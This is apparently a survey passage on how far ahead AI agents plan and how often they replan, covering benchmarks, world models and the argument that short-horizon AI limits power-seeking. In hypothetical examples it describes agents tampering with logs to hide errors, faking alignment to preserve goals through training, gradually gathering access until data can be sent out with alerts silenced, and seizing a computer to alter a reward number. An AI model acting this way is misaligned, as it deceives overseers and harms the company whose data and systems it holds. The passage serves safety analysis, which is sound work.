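| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The first choice mattered most. The methods did equally well when the researchers forced them all to start with a correct link, and they all failed when forced to start with a trap.

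The comparison between the single-step method and lookahead gives the best evidence about foresight, since both choose again after every link. Looking two steps ahead instead of one added between 5 and 7 percentage points. FLARE added about the same amount on top of that, but it also ran more simulations and used a language model to judge whole paths, so its further gain can't all be attributed to the third step of lookahead.

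FLARE combines frequent replanning with long foresight. It replans after every action, as often as the single-step method, but it looks three steps ahead, which covers most or all of a typical question.

Better planning partly made up for a weaker model. The smallest Llama model with FLARE beat GPT-4o with the single-step method in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the sixth. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, FLARE raised the success rate of a ReAct agent from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without this search, which suggests that training can provide much of the same benefit.

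Wang and colleagues warn that an agent that plans better can also pursue harmful long-term objectives or exploit weaknesses in whatever scores its plans, but they did not test for either.

### A simulated business

*CEO-Bench* tests agents on a job with much longer delays than the graph questions, which end after a few steps. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It spends money at once, but the resulting revenue and better reputation may take weeks to arrive, so an agent that judged each decision by next week's cash would have little reason to spend anything.

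Sixteen models each attempted the job three times. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. No other model finished above $1 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs.

Each week the agent also had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. Early in the simulation, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast much more accurately than three models that did badly. Foresight may have helped them, but they were also better at other things, such as finding the best advertising channel for each group of customers.

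A simple program without a language model beat all the agents, with $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. It could do well without looking ahead because its designers had chosen its settings by testing many versions in the simulation, an advantage the agents didn't have.

In the 50-day version, no model finished with more than it started with. Shortening the run changed the task length but not the planning horizon, because an agent can still plan all 50 days at the start or look only one week ahead throughout. The shorter run also cuts off the later revenue that would repay early spending, however far ahead the agent looks. To measure the value of foresight, the researchers would have to keep the business running for 500 days and judge each week's decisions by their results over, say, the next 50 days.

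*LLM-BabyBench* (2025) defines a model's "planning horizon" as the solution length at which it succeeds half the time. Like METR's time horizon, this is a measure of capability. It is about 30 actions for Kimi-K2.5, 23 to 25 for Claude models and 9 for GPT-5.4.

### When looking further ahead makes an agent worse

Lookahead worked well on the graph questions partly because the agent knew where every link led, while most agents have to guess what their actions will lead to. Gu and colleagues tested their web agent, WebDreamer, using GPT-4o on 100 tasks on real websites, with lookahead of one, two and three steps. One step of lookahead raised the success rate from 26% to 37%. Two and three steps also beat no lookahead, but did worse than one step.

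The problem arose in the imagined second and third steps, where the model tended to propose whatever action would finish the task, even if that action wasn't available on the page it had just imagined. Every option then seemed to lead to success, so the agent had less basis for choosing between them.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains why errors compound. A world model is anything that predicts what an action will lead to. When it predicts several steps, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, and small errors feed into later ones. If each step has the same independent chance of being right, the chance that a whole imagined sequence contains no mistake falls like this:

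| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | Under 0.1% |

Unreliable prediction can have the same effect as a discount factor. Suppose an agent's predictions stay right with probability q at each step, and are useless for comparing options once they go wrong. The agent should then give a reward t steps away q^t times the weight of a reward now. In the endless version of the investment example, investing is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.871. An agent with a 15% error rate per step should therefore keep working rather than invest, even if it can look any number of steps ahead. Better prediction can also give an agent a new reason to acquire power, without any change to the scaffold.

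Predictions deteriorate at very different rates. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that language models predicted the next state of a computer well but did much worse over full procedures. Giving the model relevant tutorials improved results by up to a relative 23.4%, and helped most in longer simulations. In *From Word to World* (2025), a model trained to predict text environments scored between 91% and 96% on a measure of whether action sequences planned in its simulation still worked in the real environment. But its predictions tended to drift in more open-ended environments.

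Sometimes an agent could look further ahead than its designers allow. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a planner that used 5 steps of prediction to pursue goals 20 steps away. At 15 steps, its prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing would move. Bad prediction can't explain that planner's failures, since it left most of the available predictions unused.

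Experiments with newer language models have tested only small planning depths. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), whose models included GPT-5, every model became less accurate when it had to give the next three actions instead of one. *SURGENT* (2026) varied search depth in a system that plans surgical work. Accuracy was 90.1% at a depth of one, peaked at 93.1% at three and fell to 92.7% with deeper search. These results can't show what depth would be best for a much stronger model on a two-week job.

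Strong models may also look ahead without being asked. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), GPT-5.4 could plan up to seven steps through a simple graph without writing out its reasoning. When *Embo-Harness* (2026) used recent OpenAI models to control robots, adding a separate model call to split the task into parts took more time and didn't improve performance. The controlling model could still plan on its own, so leaving out the extra call did not necessarily make it plan less far ahead.

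### How much of the benefit is foresight?

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested whether one-step lookahead helps because its predictions are right. They used 1,590 ALFWorld decisions for which they could calculate the best action. Three open models scored each available action with a note attached. When the note gave the action's true result, the models chose correctly 8 to 11 percentage points more often. When it gave the model's own prediction, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points.

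The true result helped most when the agent had to look somewhere new, because it revealed what was there. The model's most important prediction was whether an action would work at all. Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail. The two larger models did much better, but mostly predicted failures they would have avoided anyway.

Over whole tasks, by contrast, Qwen-27B's success rate rose from 81.3% without lookahead to 90.3% with its own predictions, about the same as with true results (88.8%). Yet when it went somewhere new because it had predicted that the object would be there, it was right only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place raised success to 87.3%, so such reminders could account for about two thirds of the gain from prediction.

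Experiments that remove lookahead may also remove useful reminders, and so make foresight look more valuable than it is. This makes it harder to estimate how much is lost by shortening the horizon. A designer could keep the reminders and drop the predictions, which in one experiment would have preserved most of the benefit.

Other researchers try to make the predictions more useful. *ProAct* (2026) trains a model on searches grounded in the real environment, because looking further ahead without that grounding often worsens performance. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system that combines a language model's predictions with explicit rules about which actions are possible. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) finds that more confident predictions are generally more accurate, so an agent could look ahead only when it is confident. One agent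 changed 5.3% of its actions when shown selected predictions.

An agent benefits from better predictions only if it uses them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents tended not to use a simulator even when it would have helped, and that this tendency was stronger in larger or more capable models. Some agents considered only one possible future, or overruled the simulator because they gave too much weight to their own reasoning.

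### Tasks that lose little

An agent loses little by planning only a short way ahead when each step shows whether it is getting closer to its goal. For example, an agent copying a list of independent tables can copy them in any order, and each table it copies and checks is progress. The agent also loses little when it can easily undo mistakes, because a poor choice then wastes a few steps and the agent can still switch to a better plan.

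Planning less far ahead may also lose little accuracy on well-defined questions about data. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* found that agents planning one action at a time were about as accurate as agents planning the whole task, across four models that included GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. But the agents with full plans replanned only after a failure, so the two groups differed in how often they replanned as well as in how far ahead they planned. The one-step agents also saw the whole question at every step and could have thought ahead before choosing an action.

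An agent may lose little by planning less far ahead in a very unpredictable environment, because long plans would rest on guesses. Foresight also matters less if someone else has already done the planning, as the designers of the simple business program did when they chose its rules.

The losses are largest when early choices are hard to reverse and the benefits of preparation come late. Getting access, money or computing power is often preparation, so many of the tasks where a short horizon would most discourage power-seeking are also those where it would most hurt performance. In the database job, an agent could copy and check tables with a horizon of ten commands, but someone who plans further ahead should decide what to delete, which tables to move first and what access the agent needs.

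## How often an agent should replan

Frequent replanning lets an agent catch mistakes early, but it takes more computation and can make the agent erratic. Researchers have tested different replanning intervals in games, robots and simulated rooms, with conflicting results. None of these studies measured power-seeking. In most of the language-model experiments, each plan covered the rest of the task, so the results show how the replanning interval affects the competence of agents that still plan far ahead.

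### What a new plan gains and costs

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the gain from replanning as

A_plan = average of [V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)],

where c is everything in the agent's context, V is the total future reward the agent can expect if it follows the plan, and the average runs over the new plans the model might write. The agent should replan when this gain exceeds the cost, which has three parts:

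C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The token cost is proportional to the length of the plan. The latency cost comes from the time the model spends writing it. The last part is the harm from changing course too often, which Paglieri and colleagues model as

C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1 and quality runs from 0 to 1. An agent that plans at every step with a quality of 0.6 pays 0.4. It could reduce this to 0.1 by planning at every fourth step, or by raising the quality of its plans to 0.9 and still planning at every step. These formulas are a way of thinking about the problem, since nobody calculated the gain or the instability in the experiments.

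Replanning usually helps more as the old plan ages. Plans go out of date faster if they are detailed, rest on poor predictions, or concern surroundings that change easily. In the database job, "move the customers before their orders" could remain good advice for two weeks, while a list of forty exact commands might fail at the first table with an unexpected name.

A simple model shows why the best interval can lie between the extremes. Suppose making a new plan reduces the agent's reward by 2 units, and each step taken on a plan that is k steps old reduces it by 0.25k units. If the agent replans every m steps, its average loss per step is 2/m + 0.25 × (m − 1)/2.

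| Steps between plans | Loss from making plans | Loss from old plans | Total loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 1.88 | 2.00 |

If making a plan causes a loss of c, and the plan loses b in value for each step it ages, the best interval between plans is √(2c/b) steps, or one step if that is larger. The agent in the table would do best to replan at every step if b were sixteen times as large or c were a sixteenth as large.

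### Fixed intervals in two games

Paglieri and colleagues tested fixed replanning intervals with Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, without extra training. They used two games. The first was Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fends off creatures, earning a reward for each of 22 achievements. In the second, the agent searched for a target in a network of points but could see only the part around its current position. They ran each interval 100 times in each game and always prompted the model for a plan to complete the whole task.

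The model did best at an intermediate interval in both games. The table shows the Crafter results, along with those of smaller Llama models the researchers trained later.

| Model | When it plans | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
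| 8B, trained without plans | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, trained with plans | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The large model scored barely higher when it planned at every step than when it never planned, and it used about 70 times as many tokens. The four-step interval's advantage is only 0.03, and that figure is slightly too high because the interval was picked as the best of several after the results were known.

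Planning at every step may have gone wrong because the agent kept changing its mind. In the network search, the researchers counted how often an agent returned to the point it had occupied two steps before, and an agent that planned at every step did this most. An agent that never planned also did it often, so a plan seems to reduce backtracking as long as the agent keeps to it for a while.

Other models had different best intervals. The untrained 8B model got worse at Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at the network search with no plan or with one every 16 steps, which nearly always meant a single plan at the start. The researchers suspect the search was too easy for it to need more planning. Constant planning clearly hurt Gemini on Crafter, but partly because it sometimes confused the markers around a plan with those it had learned to use for its reasoning. A model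 trained on the right format might not have that problem.

### Agents that choose when to plan

Alternatively, the agent can decide when to replan. When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never, so the researchers trained an 8B model to choose when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the 70B model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then used reinforcement learning. The trained agent planned less often as it improved, wrote shorter plans, and ended slightly ahead of the 70B model's best result while using 85% fewer tokens.

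The imitation stage was essential. Without it, an 8B model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.210 when it could plan and 0.274 when it could not. Its plans were evidently bad enough to lower its score, and it didn't learn to write better ones from the reward alone.

The researchers also tried penalizing the agent for every token of a plan. It wrote fewer and shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that by then the agent had absorbed much of the planning into its weights. If so, the number of plans an agent writes down is a poor measure of how much it plans.

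Written plans also let people steer the trained agent. When people wrote the plans, the agent collected a diamond, the game's final achievement, after about 20 attempts. It never collected one on its own.

### Robots with and without their previous plan

Wang and colleagues varied the replanning interval for a simulated robot arm that sorts objects on a table. They tested three models that take images as well as text (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick) on four tasks, for a total of 12 scenarios. The tasks had rules about order, such as placing the lemon before the soup can. Nothing on the table moved unless the robot moved it. They gave each planner the same 50 starting arrangements and the same first plan.

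The robot replanned after every two actions, after half the number of actions the task needed, or after that full number. It also replanned whenever an action failed. In a separate comparison, it started each new plan from scratch, without the warm start of its previous plan and a record of which actions had worked. Averaging the published completion rates over the 12 scenarios gives:

| When the robot replans | With its previous plan | From scratch |
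|---|---|---|
| Never | 25% | Does not apply |
| After the full number of actions | 40% | Not tested |
| After half the number | 50% | 26% |
| After every two actions | 55% | 32% |

The shortest replanning interval had the best completion rate in 10 of the 12 scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only 2. Wang and colleagues conclude that the interval doesn't matter much if the planner has a warm start. That may be too strong. With 50 trials for each planner, a difference has to be about 28 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected, so the tests would have missed most real improvements. The result in 10 of 12 scenarios is some evidence of a modest benefit, although the scenarios aren't independent because they share models and tasks.

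The benefit also depends heavily on the model, because replanning can fix a plan or make it worse, and models differ in which they do more often. In a task that involved packing coloured blocks into a basket, Gemini completed 78% of trials when it replanned after every two actions and 34% at the longest interval. Llama showed the opposite pattern, completing 80% at the longest interval and 31% at the shortest.

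Starting from the previous plan (a warm start) made a much larger difference than the replanning interval. It raised the completion rate in 21 of 24 comparisons, 13 of them significantly, and the average gain across the 21 was 28.2 percentage points. Some planners did far worse without it. When Llama replanned after every two actions in the fruit-sorting task, it completed 59% of trials with its previous plan and none without it. A robot that replanned from scratch halfway through a task did hardly better, on average, than one that never replanned.

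Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fact that each plan made from scratch is an independent attempt. Suppose a fresh plan has a 90% chance of fitting in with what the robot has already done. The chance that every plan fits is 81% after two replans and 35% after ten, so replanning more often makes failure more likely. When the model can see its old plan, it can usually continue with it. It was also told in the prompt that it need not change the remaining actions if they would finish the task.

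An agent that replans often therefore gets much of its competence from the plan it carries over. Its behavior is more like repeatedly checking one long plan than making many short ones. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the plan and how much from the record of failed actions, because the model always received both or neither.

Carrying a plan over also preserves its mistakes. With a warm start, the models introduced new violations of the ordering rules less often in 21 of the 24 comparisons, but in 16 they were also less likely to correct existing violations. A long-range aim written into the plan could persist in the same way, but discarding the plan to prevent that could make the agent much less competent.

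### Two results in favour of replanning

In another experiment, the shortest replanning interval clearly did best. In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B Llama model to write a plan for the whole task and carry it out. At each step the model kept the part of the plan it had already executed and revised the rest. The researchers then tested longer intervals in BabyAI, a grid of rooms and doors where an agent follows instructions such as fetching a particular object.

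| Steps between updates | Success | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.24% | 15.8 |
| 2 | 62.57% | 18.2 |
| 5 | 53.28% | 24.5 |

Updating the plan every five steps instead of every step lowered success by 14.96 percentage points. It also increased the number of steps the agent took by more than half, presumably because the agent followed outdated plans into dead ends. Lu and colleagues point out that planning more often therefore saves time in execution.

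But they had trained the model to update its plan at every step, so it had not trained on the longer intervals. A model trained to update every five steps might have written plans that lasted longer. The test also covered only one model in one environment. Paglieri and colleagues' agent had trained on longer intervals and learned to plan less often, which suggests the best interval for a trained agent depends partly on the interval it trained with.

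In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied replanning after a failure instead of at fixed intervals. Their agents attempted 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. An agent first divided the task into subgoals, then tried to achieve each one by clicking, typing and searching. If it repeatedly failed at a subgoal, it could replan once, either continuing from its last success or starting again.

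With GPT-5 nano, the agent's new plans were less similar than its first plans to the ones people had written for the same tasks. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart in the agent's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% when the agent planned in ordinary English, and from 67.7% to 59.0% when it used a formal planning language. Yet the agent completed more of its subgoals and tasks after replanning. It had written the first plan from the home page, guessing how the rest of the site worked, and had seen some of the site by the time it wrote the second.

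Some of the drop in similarity may be an artefact, because an agent that decided to continue was told to list only the remaining steps, so finished steps could count as missing. The improvement in success also calls for some caution, because replanning gave the agent a second attempt as well as a better plan. Another reason for caution is that a language model judged the results. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 43 of the 50 final outcomes they checked.

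Replanning helps less when an agent fails because it carries out its plans badly. Even with plans based on the human plans, GPT-5 nano succeeded in only 36.4% of tasks, because it pressed the wrong buttons, followed links that didn't exist and repeated actions that had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash was worse at carrying out its plans and gained little from revising them.

### Why the best interval varies

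Most of the disagreement could come from differences in how well the agent predicts the effects of its actions, how often unexpected things happen around it, and how good its new plans are. Poor predictions and frequent unexpected events make a plan go out of date faster, which favours a short interval between replans. A longer interval is better when new plans are bad or inconsistent, because each replan then does more harm.

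*AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first two for controllers that plan with learned models of their surroundings, which are not language models. It proves an upper bound on the loss from reusing a plan. The bound grows with the number of steps reused, the accumulated prediction error, and the sensitivity of the system, meaning how much a small deviation grows from one step to the next. A deviation that doubles at each step is 32 times as large after five steps, compared with only 1.6 times if it grows by a tenth at each step. The best replanning interval can therefore change within one task. For example, a robot opening a door needs to replan more often when it pushes near the hinge than near the handle, because near the hinge a small movement of its hand turns the door further.

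Plan quality can matter as much as how often an agent replans. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated controller that pushed a T-shaped block to a target. It succeeded in 33.7 of 64 tasks on average when it replanned at every step and in 16.8 when it replanned every four steps, but replanning at every step also used four times as much computation. When the researchers matched the computation by giving the four-step controller four times as many rounds to improve each plan, it succeeded in 34.2 tasks. They chose this comparison after seeing the other results, so it needs repeating.

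The difference in that system probably arose because a hurried search produces a mediocre plan, and searching again at the next step gives the controller another chance to improve it. Prediction error wasn't the main cause, since a planner that used the simulator itself, and so predicted perfectly, lost about as many tasks when it switched from replanning at every step to every fourth step.

The experiments with language models fit this account fairly well. An agent in BabyAI learns something whenever it enters a room, and the PilotRL model was trained to revise its plans, so revising at every step helped. Crafter also produces many unexpected events, but the untrained 70B model seems to have lost more by changing its plans than it gained from new information. The robot's own mistakes were the only unexpected events on its table, so replanning helped mainly by correcting a poor first plan.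 The web agents' first plans were guesses about sites they hadn't seen, and a single revision made a large difference. But no one has varied all three factors in a single language-model agent, and these studies also differ in models, training and measures of success.

### Replanning when it is needed

If the best interval changes during a task, a scaffold can save computation by replanning only when the current plan has become unreliable. AdaReP, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, compares the actual state at each step with the state that the plan predicted. It replans if the difference d exceeds a tolerance

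ε = ε₀ × exp(−αd̄) × exp(−βL̄),

or if the plan has run out. Here d̄ is the recent average of the difference, L̄ is a recent estimate of the system's sensitivity, and ε₀, α and β are settings. The tolerance shrinks when predictions have been going wrong or when small deviations are having large effects, so the controller replans sooner.

On 30 simulated control tasks, AdaReP made 54.5% fewer calls to the predictive model than replanning at every step, with almost the same average score. On a real robot arm that opened doors and moved blocks, it made over 80% fewer calls and succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, against 34 of 50 for replanning at every step. The two-trial difference could easily be due to chance.

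It is less certain that the timing of each replan explains AdaReP's savings. Zhang and colleagues tested four simpler rules of this type, including one that replans when the difference from the prediction exceeds a fixed tolerance. They compared each rule with a control that used the schedule the rule had produced on a different task. The control therefore replanned just as often and at the same points in the run, but without regard to what was happening in the current task. None of the rules clearly beat this control. Much of the rules' advantage over random timing apparently came from replanning more often early in each run, which a designer could schedule without any monitoring. Zhang and colleagues didn't test AdaReP itself, and their result doesn't contradict its savings.

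Replanning with a language model can also be slow. Crafter waits while the model replans, but a moving robot may not be able to. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, found that a simulated robot navigating a building reached its destination every time, but 85.5% of its replanning calls missed a 2.5-second deadline. The prompt grew with the record of earlier steps, and longer prompts take longer to process.

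The BRACE controller replans only when something triggers it, such as a failed action or a hazard. It also waits a minimum number of steps after the last call to the model and after the last change of plan, though repeated failures can override these limits. Before each call, it removes the parts of the prompt that a small trained predictor rates as least useful. Across several simulators, this reduced the text in each call by 62% to 92%, and the robot in the building missed its deadline on only 4.7% of calls. In a harder factory task, the robot failed both when it kept its first plan and when it replanned without these limits, but it succeeded in 80% of trials with BRACE.

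## Whether short-horizon systems can do long projects

In the database job, someone who looks further ahead should decide what to delete and what access to grant, but doesn't have to do the copying. People could divide other long projects the same way, keeping the long-term goal themselves and giving AI systems short pieces of work that someone can check. If this worked for whole companies and research programmes, people could get much of the value of advanced AI without building agents that have a reason to gather power over months.

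### The case for short-term systems

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made this case in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a program that meets a specification. Leading a company for ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. A system with a short-term goal in this sense may still plan hundreds of steps ahead while it designs a bridge. It resembles an agent with a fixed end date, because nothing that happens after the design is finished counts toward its goal.

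Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They doubt that such systems would leave people who rely on short-term AI far behind. An AI that tried to take control would face people using short-term AI to secure their networks, write their software and simulate their decisions. They therefore compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and one run entirely by AI.

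Barak and Edelman mainly argue that greater intelligence would help much more with engineering than with strategy, because it improves long-range predictions less than short-range ones. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which future heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, lower than future doctors, who scored about 1.2 above.

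They also expected long-term training to be difficult. Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. About 60% of attempts would finish a ten-step task, but only 0.6% would finish a hundred-step task. Developers would therefore train powerful systems on short objectives, and these systems would have no consistent reason to develop long-term goals that didn't help with those objectives.

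This second argument is weaker now because developers use reinforcement learning on jobs that span many sessions. The argument about prediction has held up better. In *CEO-Bench*, a simple rule-based program earned more over 500 simulated days than any language model, although the program's designers had tuned it in the same simulation.

### Replies to the essay

A critic in the essay's online discussion agreed that AI would have its greatest advantage on short, well-defined tasks, and that focusing on them could delay serious danger for a long time. But the critic thought the test scores showed very little, because chief executives also need experience and abilities that such tests don't measure. The critic also took executives' high pay as a sign that companies think their ability matters.

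The critic's main objection was that training can produce long-term goals even if developers want only short-term work. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for how well its software runs in the first hour after release. The agent can score well by writing good software or by hiding errors from the logs. A month later, the company discovers altered logs and trains the agent not to alter them. The agent may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later, which requires it to care about what people find out next month. The critic guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

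Long-term goals could also survive training that rewards only short-term results. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to score well so that training doesn't change the goal. Its scores would look the same as those of an agent that cared only about the score. The critic gave this about a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that simple measures wouldn't fix.

In reply, the essay's defenders described a company that uses separate AI systems to write code, test it and evaluate the results. Each system would have its own objective, and managers would approve a feature only if it improved something they could understand, such as the website's speed. Faked results would hurt the company, so it would have a reason to investigate them. The critic compared this to a layperson supervising senior engineers who argue about one another's work and care only about looking good that day. Such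 supervision may work if the gap in expertise is small, but the supervisor can't always tell which engineer is right.

Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that scientists and engineers have long-term goals too. Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in topology, but nobody knew whether it would be useful until Perelman turned it into a proof. The benefits of early decisions about a program's structure can likewise take years to appear. This is a problem for the proposed division of labour, because some valuable work can't be judged piece by piece as each part is finished.

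### Short-horizon help with alignment research

Carlsmith considers a narrower use, AI safety research. Much of this work consists of tasks that people can check fairly soon, such as finding bugs in a codebase, running a short experiment, testing a system's security or drafting a research paper. A system doesn't seem to need goals that extend beyond these tasks to do them. People could themselves consider the long-term effects of its proposals.

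One objection is that safety may also require a much larger project, such as preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argues that this could be too hard for people and could require a powerful AI that optimises for long-term consequences, which is the kind of AI people have most reason to fear.

Carlsmith answers with an example. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but you don't know how. An AI suggests a plan and then, as events unfold, one next step at a time. Its only goal is for you to reward its latest suggestion, and it can't seize control of the reward. If you can recognise a good step, its best strategy is to suggest steps that really lead to the billion dollars. You would then be using superhuman planning to pursue a long-term goal that the AI doesn't have.

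This works like the overseer's approval in myopic training, so it also depends on how well the person can judge plans. If the AI can persuade the person to reward bad plans, Carlsmith expects it to produce plans that look good but fail, rather than plans designed to help an AI take over. That is reassuring only if the AI has no goal beyond the next reward. Carlsmith acknowledges that developers may be unable to control whether it has one, and that some essential tasks may be too difficult for people even to check.

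Some critics think the dangerous part of long-term planning can't be separated from the useful part. If a short-sighted AI accurately imitates a far-sighted planner who would deceive people, it will deceive them too, but if it imitates the planner inaccurately, it may be useless. Defenders reply that the AI should imitate only planners who wouldn't deceive anyone, but this requires finding one who is also capable enough.

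### Dividing up the database job

The two-week migration shows what people would have to do under this arrangement. The table lists five decisions that need foresight.

| Decision | Why it matters later | Who decides | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tables to move first | Customer orders won't load until the customers are there | An engineer | The next table to copy |
| Whether to keep the change log | The second week's updates depend on it | The engineer | A rule against deleting it |
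| What access to allow | The difficult tables need special permission | The security team | Temporary access to one table |
| How much disk space to reserve | The copy could fill the server | The engineer, using an AI system's forecast | A fixed allowance |
| When to switch to the new server | An incomplete copy would interrupt service | The manager | A list of final checks |

AI can help with these decisions without making them. In Barak and Edelman's "AI advisor" model, a system simulates the effects of each choice and explains its recommendation in terms people can evaluate. It might estimate that broader access would save forty commands, and the security team could decide whether this was worth the risk. Barak and Edelman contrast this with an "AI CEO" whose strategy has no short explanation, so people have to follow it blindly for years before they see any benefit.

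If the 600-command job is split into pieces of ten commands and each piece takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take ten hours. Reviewing every command separately, also at ten minutes each, would take 100 hours. Larger pieces reduce the reviewer's workload, but they also let the agent do more before anyone checks.

A reviewer who checks each piece carefully could still miss a problem that builds up slowly. On day two, the agent asks to read the customer tables so that it can count their rows. On day four, it asks to store a password in a script so that copying can continue overnight. On day seven, it asks for an opening in the firewall to send data to the new server, which belongs to another company. On day nine, it asks to silence an alert that the copying keeps setting off. The reviewer approves every request because each has a good explanation.

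By day ten, an unattended script can read every customer record and send it outside the company without setting off the alert. No agent had to plan this. The original agent may never misuse the script, but a later agent could find that most of the work of gaining access is done, and so might have a reason to finish it even with a very short horizon.

The company could avoid this by making access expire when each piece of work ends and by showing the reviewer everything still in force alongside each new request. Someone also has to be responsible for the whole project. If five employees each approve one piece, people are in charge of every decision, but nobody is looking at the combined effect.

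### When a short horizon is long enough to do harm

As AI systems become more capable, they can do more within the same horizon. Suppose an agent needs 40 commands to obtain a password that will double its speed. By the earlier formula, getting the password is worthwhile only if the agent looks more than 80 commands ahead. An agent that is better at hacking might need only four commands, which lowers the threshold to eight. A horizon of 20 would then deter the first agent but not the second. To keep the same protection, the designer would have to shorten the horizon as agents improved, which would also discourage useful preparation.

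Limits in hours have the same problem. An agent that runs one command per second can run 3,600 in an hour, six times as many as the database job needs. A very capable system might break into important computers or cause other serious harm in that time. Restricting its permissions or requiring approval for particular commands would protect people however quickly it worked.

A short-sighted system could also take power that it had never planned to acquire, because people might do the preparation that its short horizon rules out. One example in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay is a system that writes long-term business plans but cares only about lowering one number in the computer's memory, the one that recorded its prediction error during training. It has no reason to manipulate people into lowering the number next month. But suppose its plans succeed and the company gives it more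 and more resources. If it then finds that it can take over the computer and change the number immediately, it has a reason to do so.

### Damage after the horizon

Short-sighted agents can also do harm by neglecting things that people would want them to protect. Suppose the migration agent leaves temporary files on a server that it shares with other teams. Removing them takes one command, while leaving them slows the agent's later work by the equivalent of a tenth of a command at each step. If the agent counts only ten commands, including the cleanup, then cleaning up saves 0.9 commands' worth of work, which is less than the one command it takes, so the agent leaves the files there. Over the remaining 599 commands of the job, this wastes about 60 commands' worth of work and slows the other teams' work too.

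A far-sighted agent that cared about the company would remove the files. A longer horizon generally makes an agent with good goals safer as well as more useful, because the agent can consider more of the harm it might do. But it gives an agent with bad goals more reason to acquire power. Designers who can't tell which kind of agent they have must weigh the possible outcomes. For example, if a longer horizon would gain 10 units with good goals and lose 1,000 with bad ones, it would be worth having only when the chance of good goals was above 99%.

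People can supply some of the missing foresight by writing rules. An agent can follow an instruction to remove its temporary files after each table without predicting next week's disk usage. But people have to anticipate the problem, and they may miss unusual forms of damage. Carlsmith points out that developers already want models to consider some distant harms. They want a model to refuse to help build a bomb, for instance, even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

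### Pressure for longer horizons

Agents can complete increasingly long tasks, which makes dividing the work less attractive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on METR's original plot, leading models could complete tasks that doubled in length every four months, measured in human working time. The update adds much longer tasks. At the four-month doubling rate, if agents could manage a 20-hour task today, they would manage an 80-hour one, or two working weeks for a person, in eight months.

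The trend looks more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how uncertainty about human completion times affects an earlier METR analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

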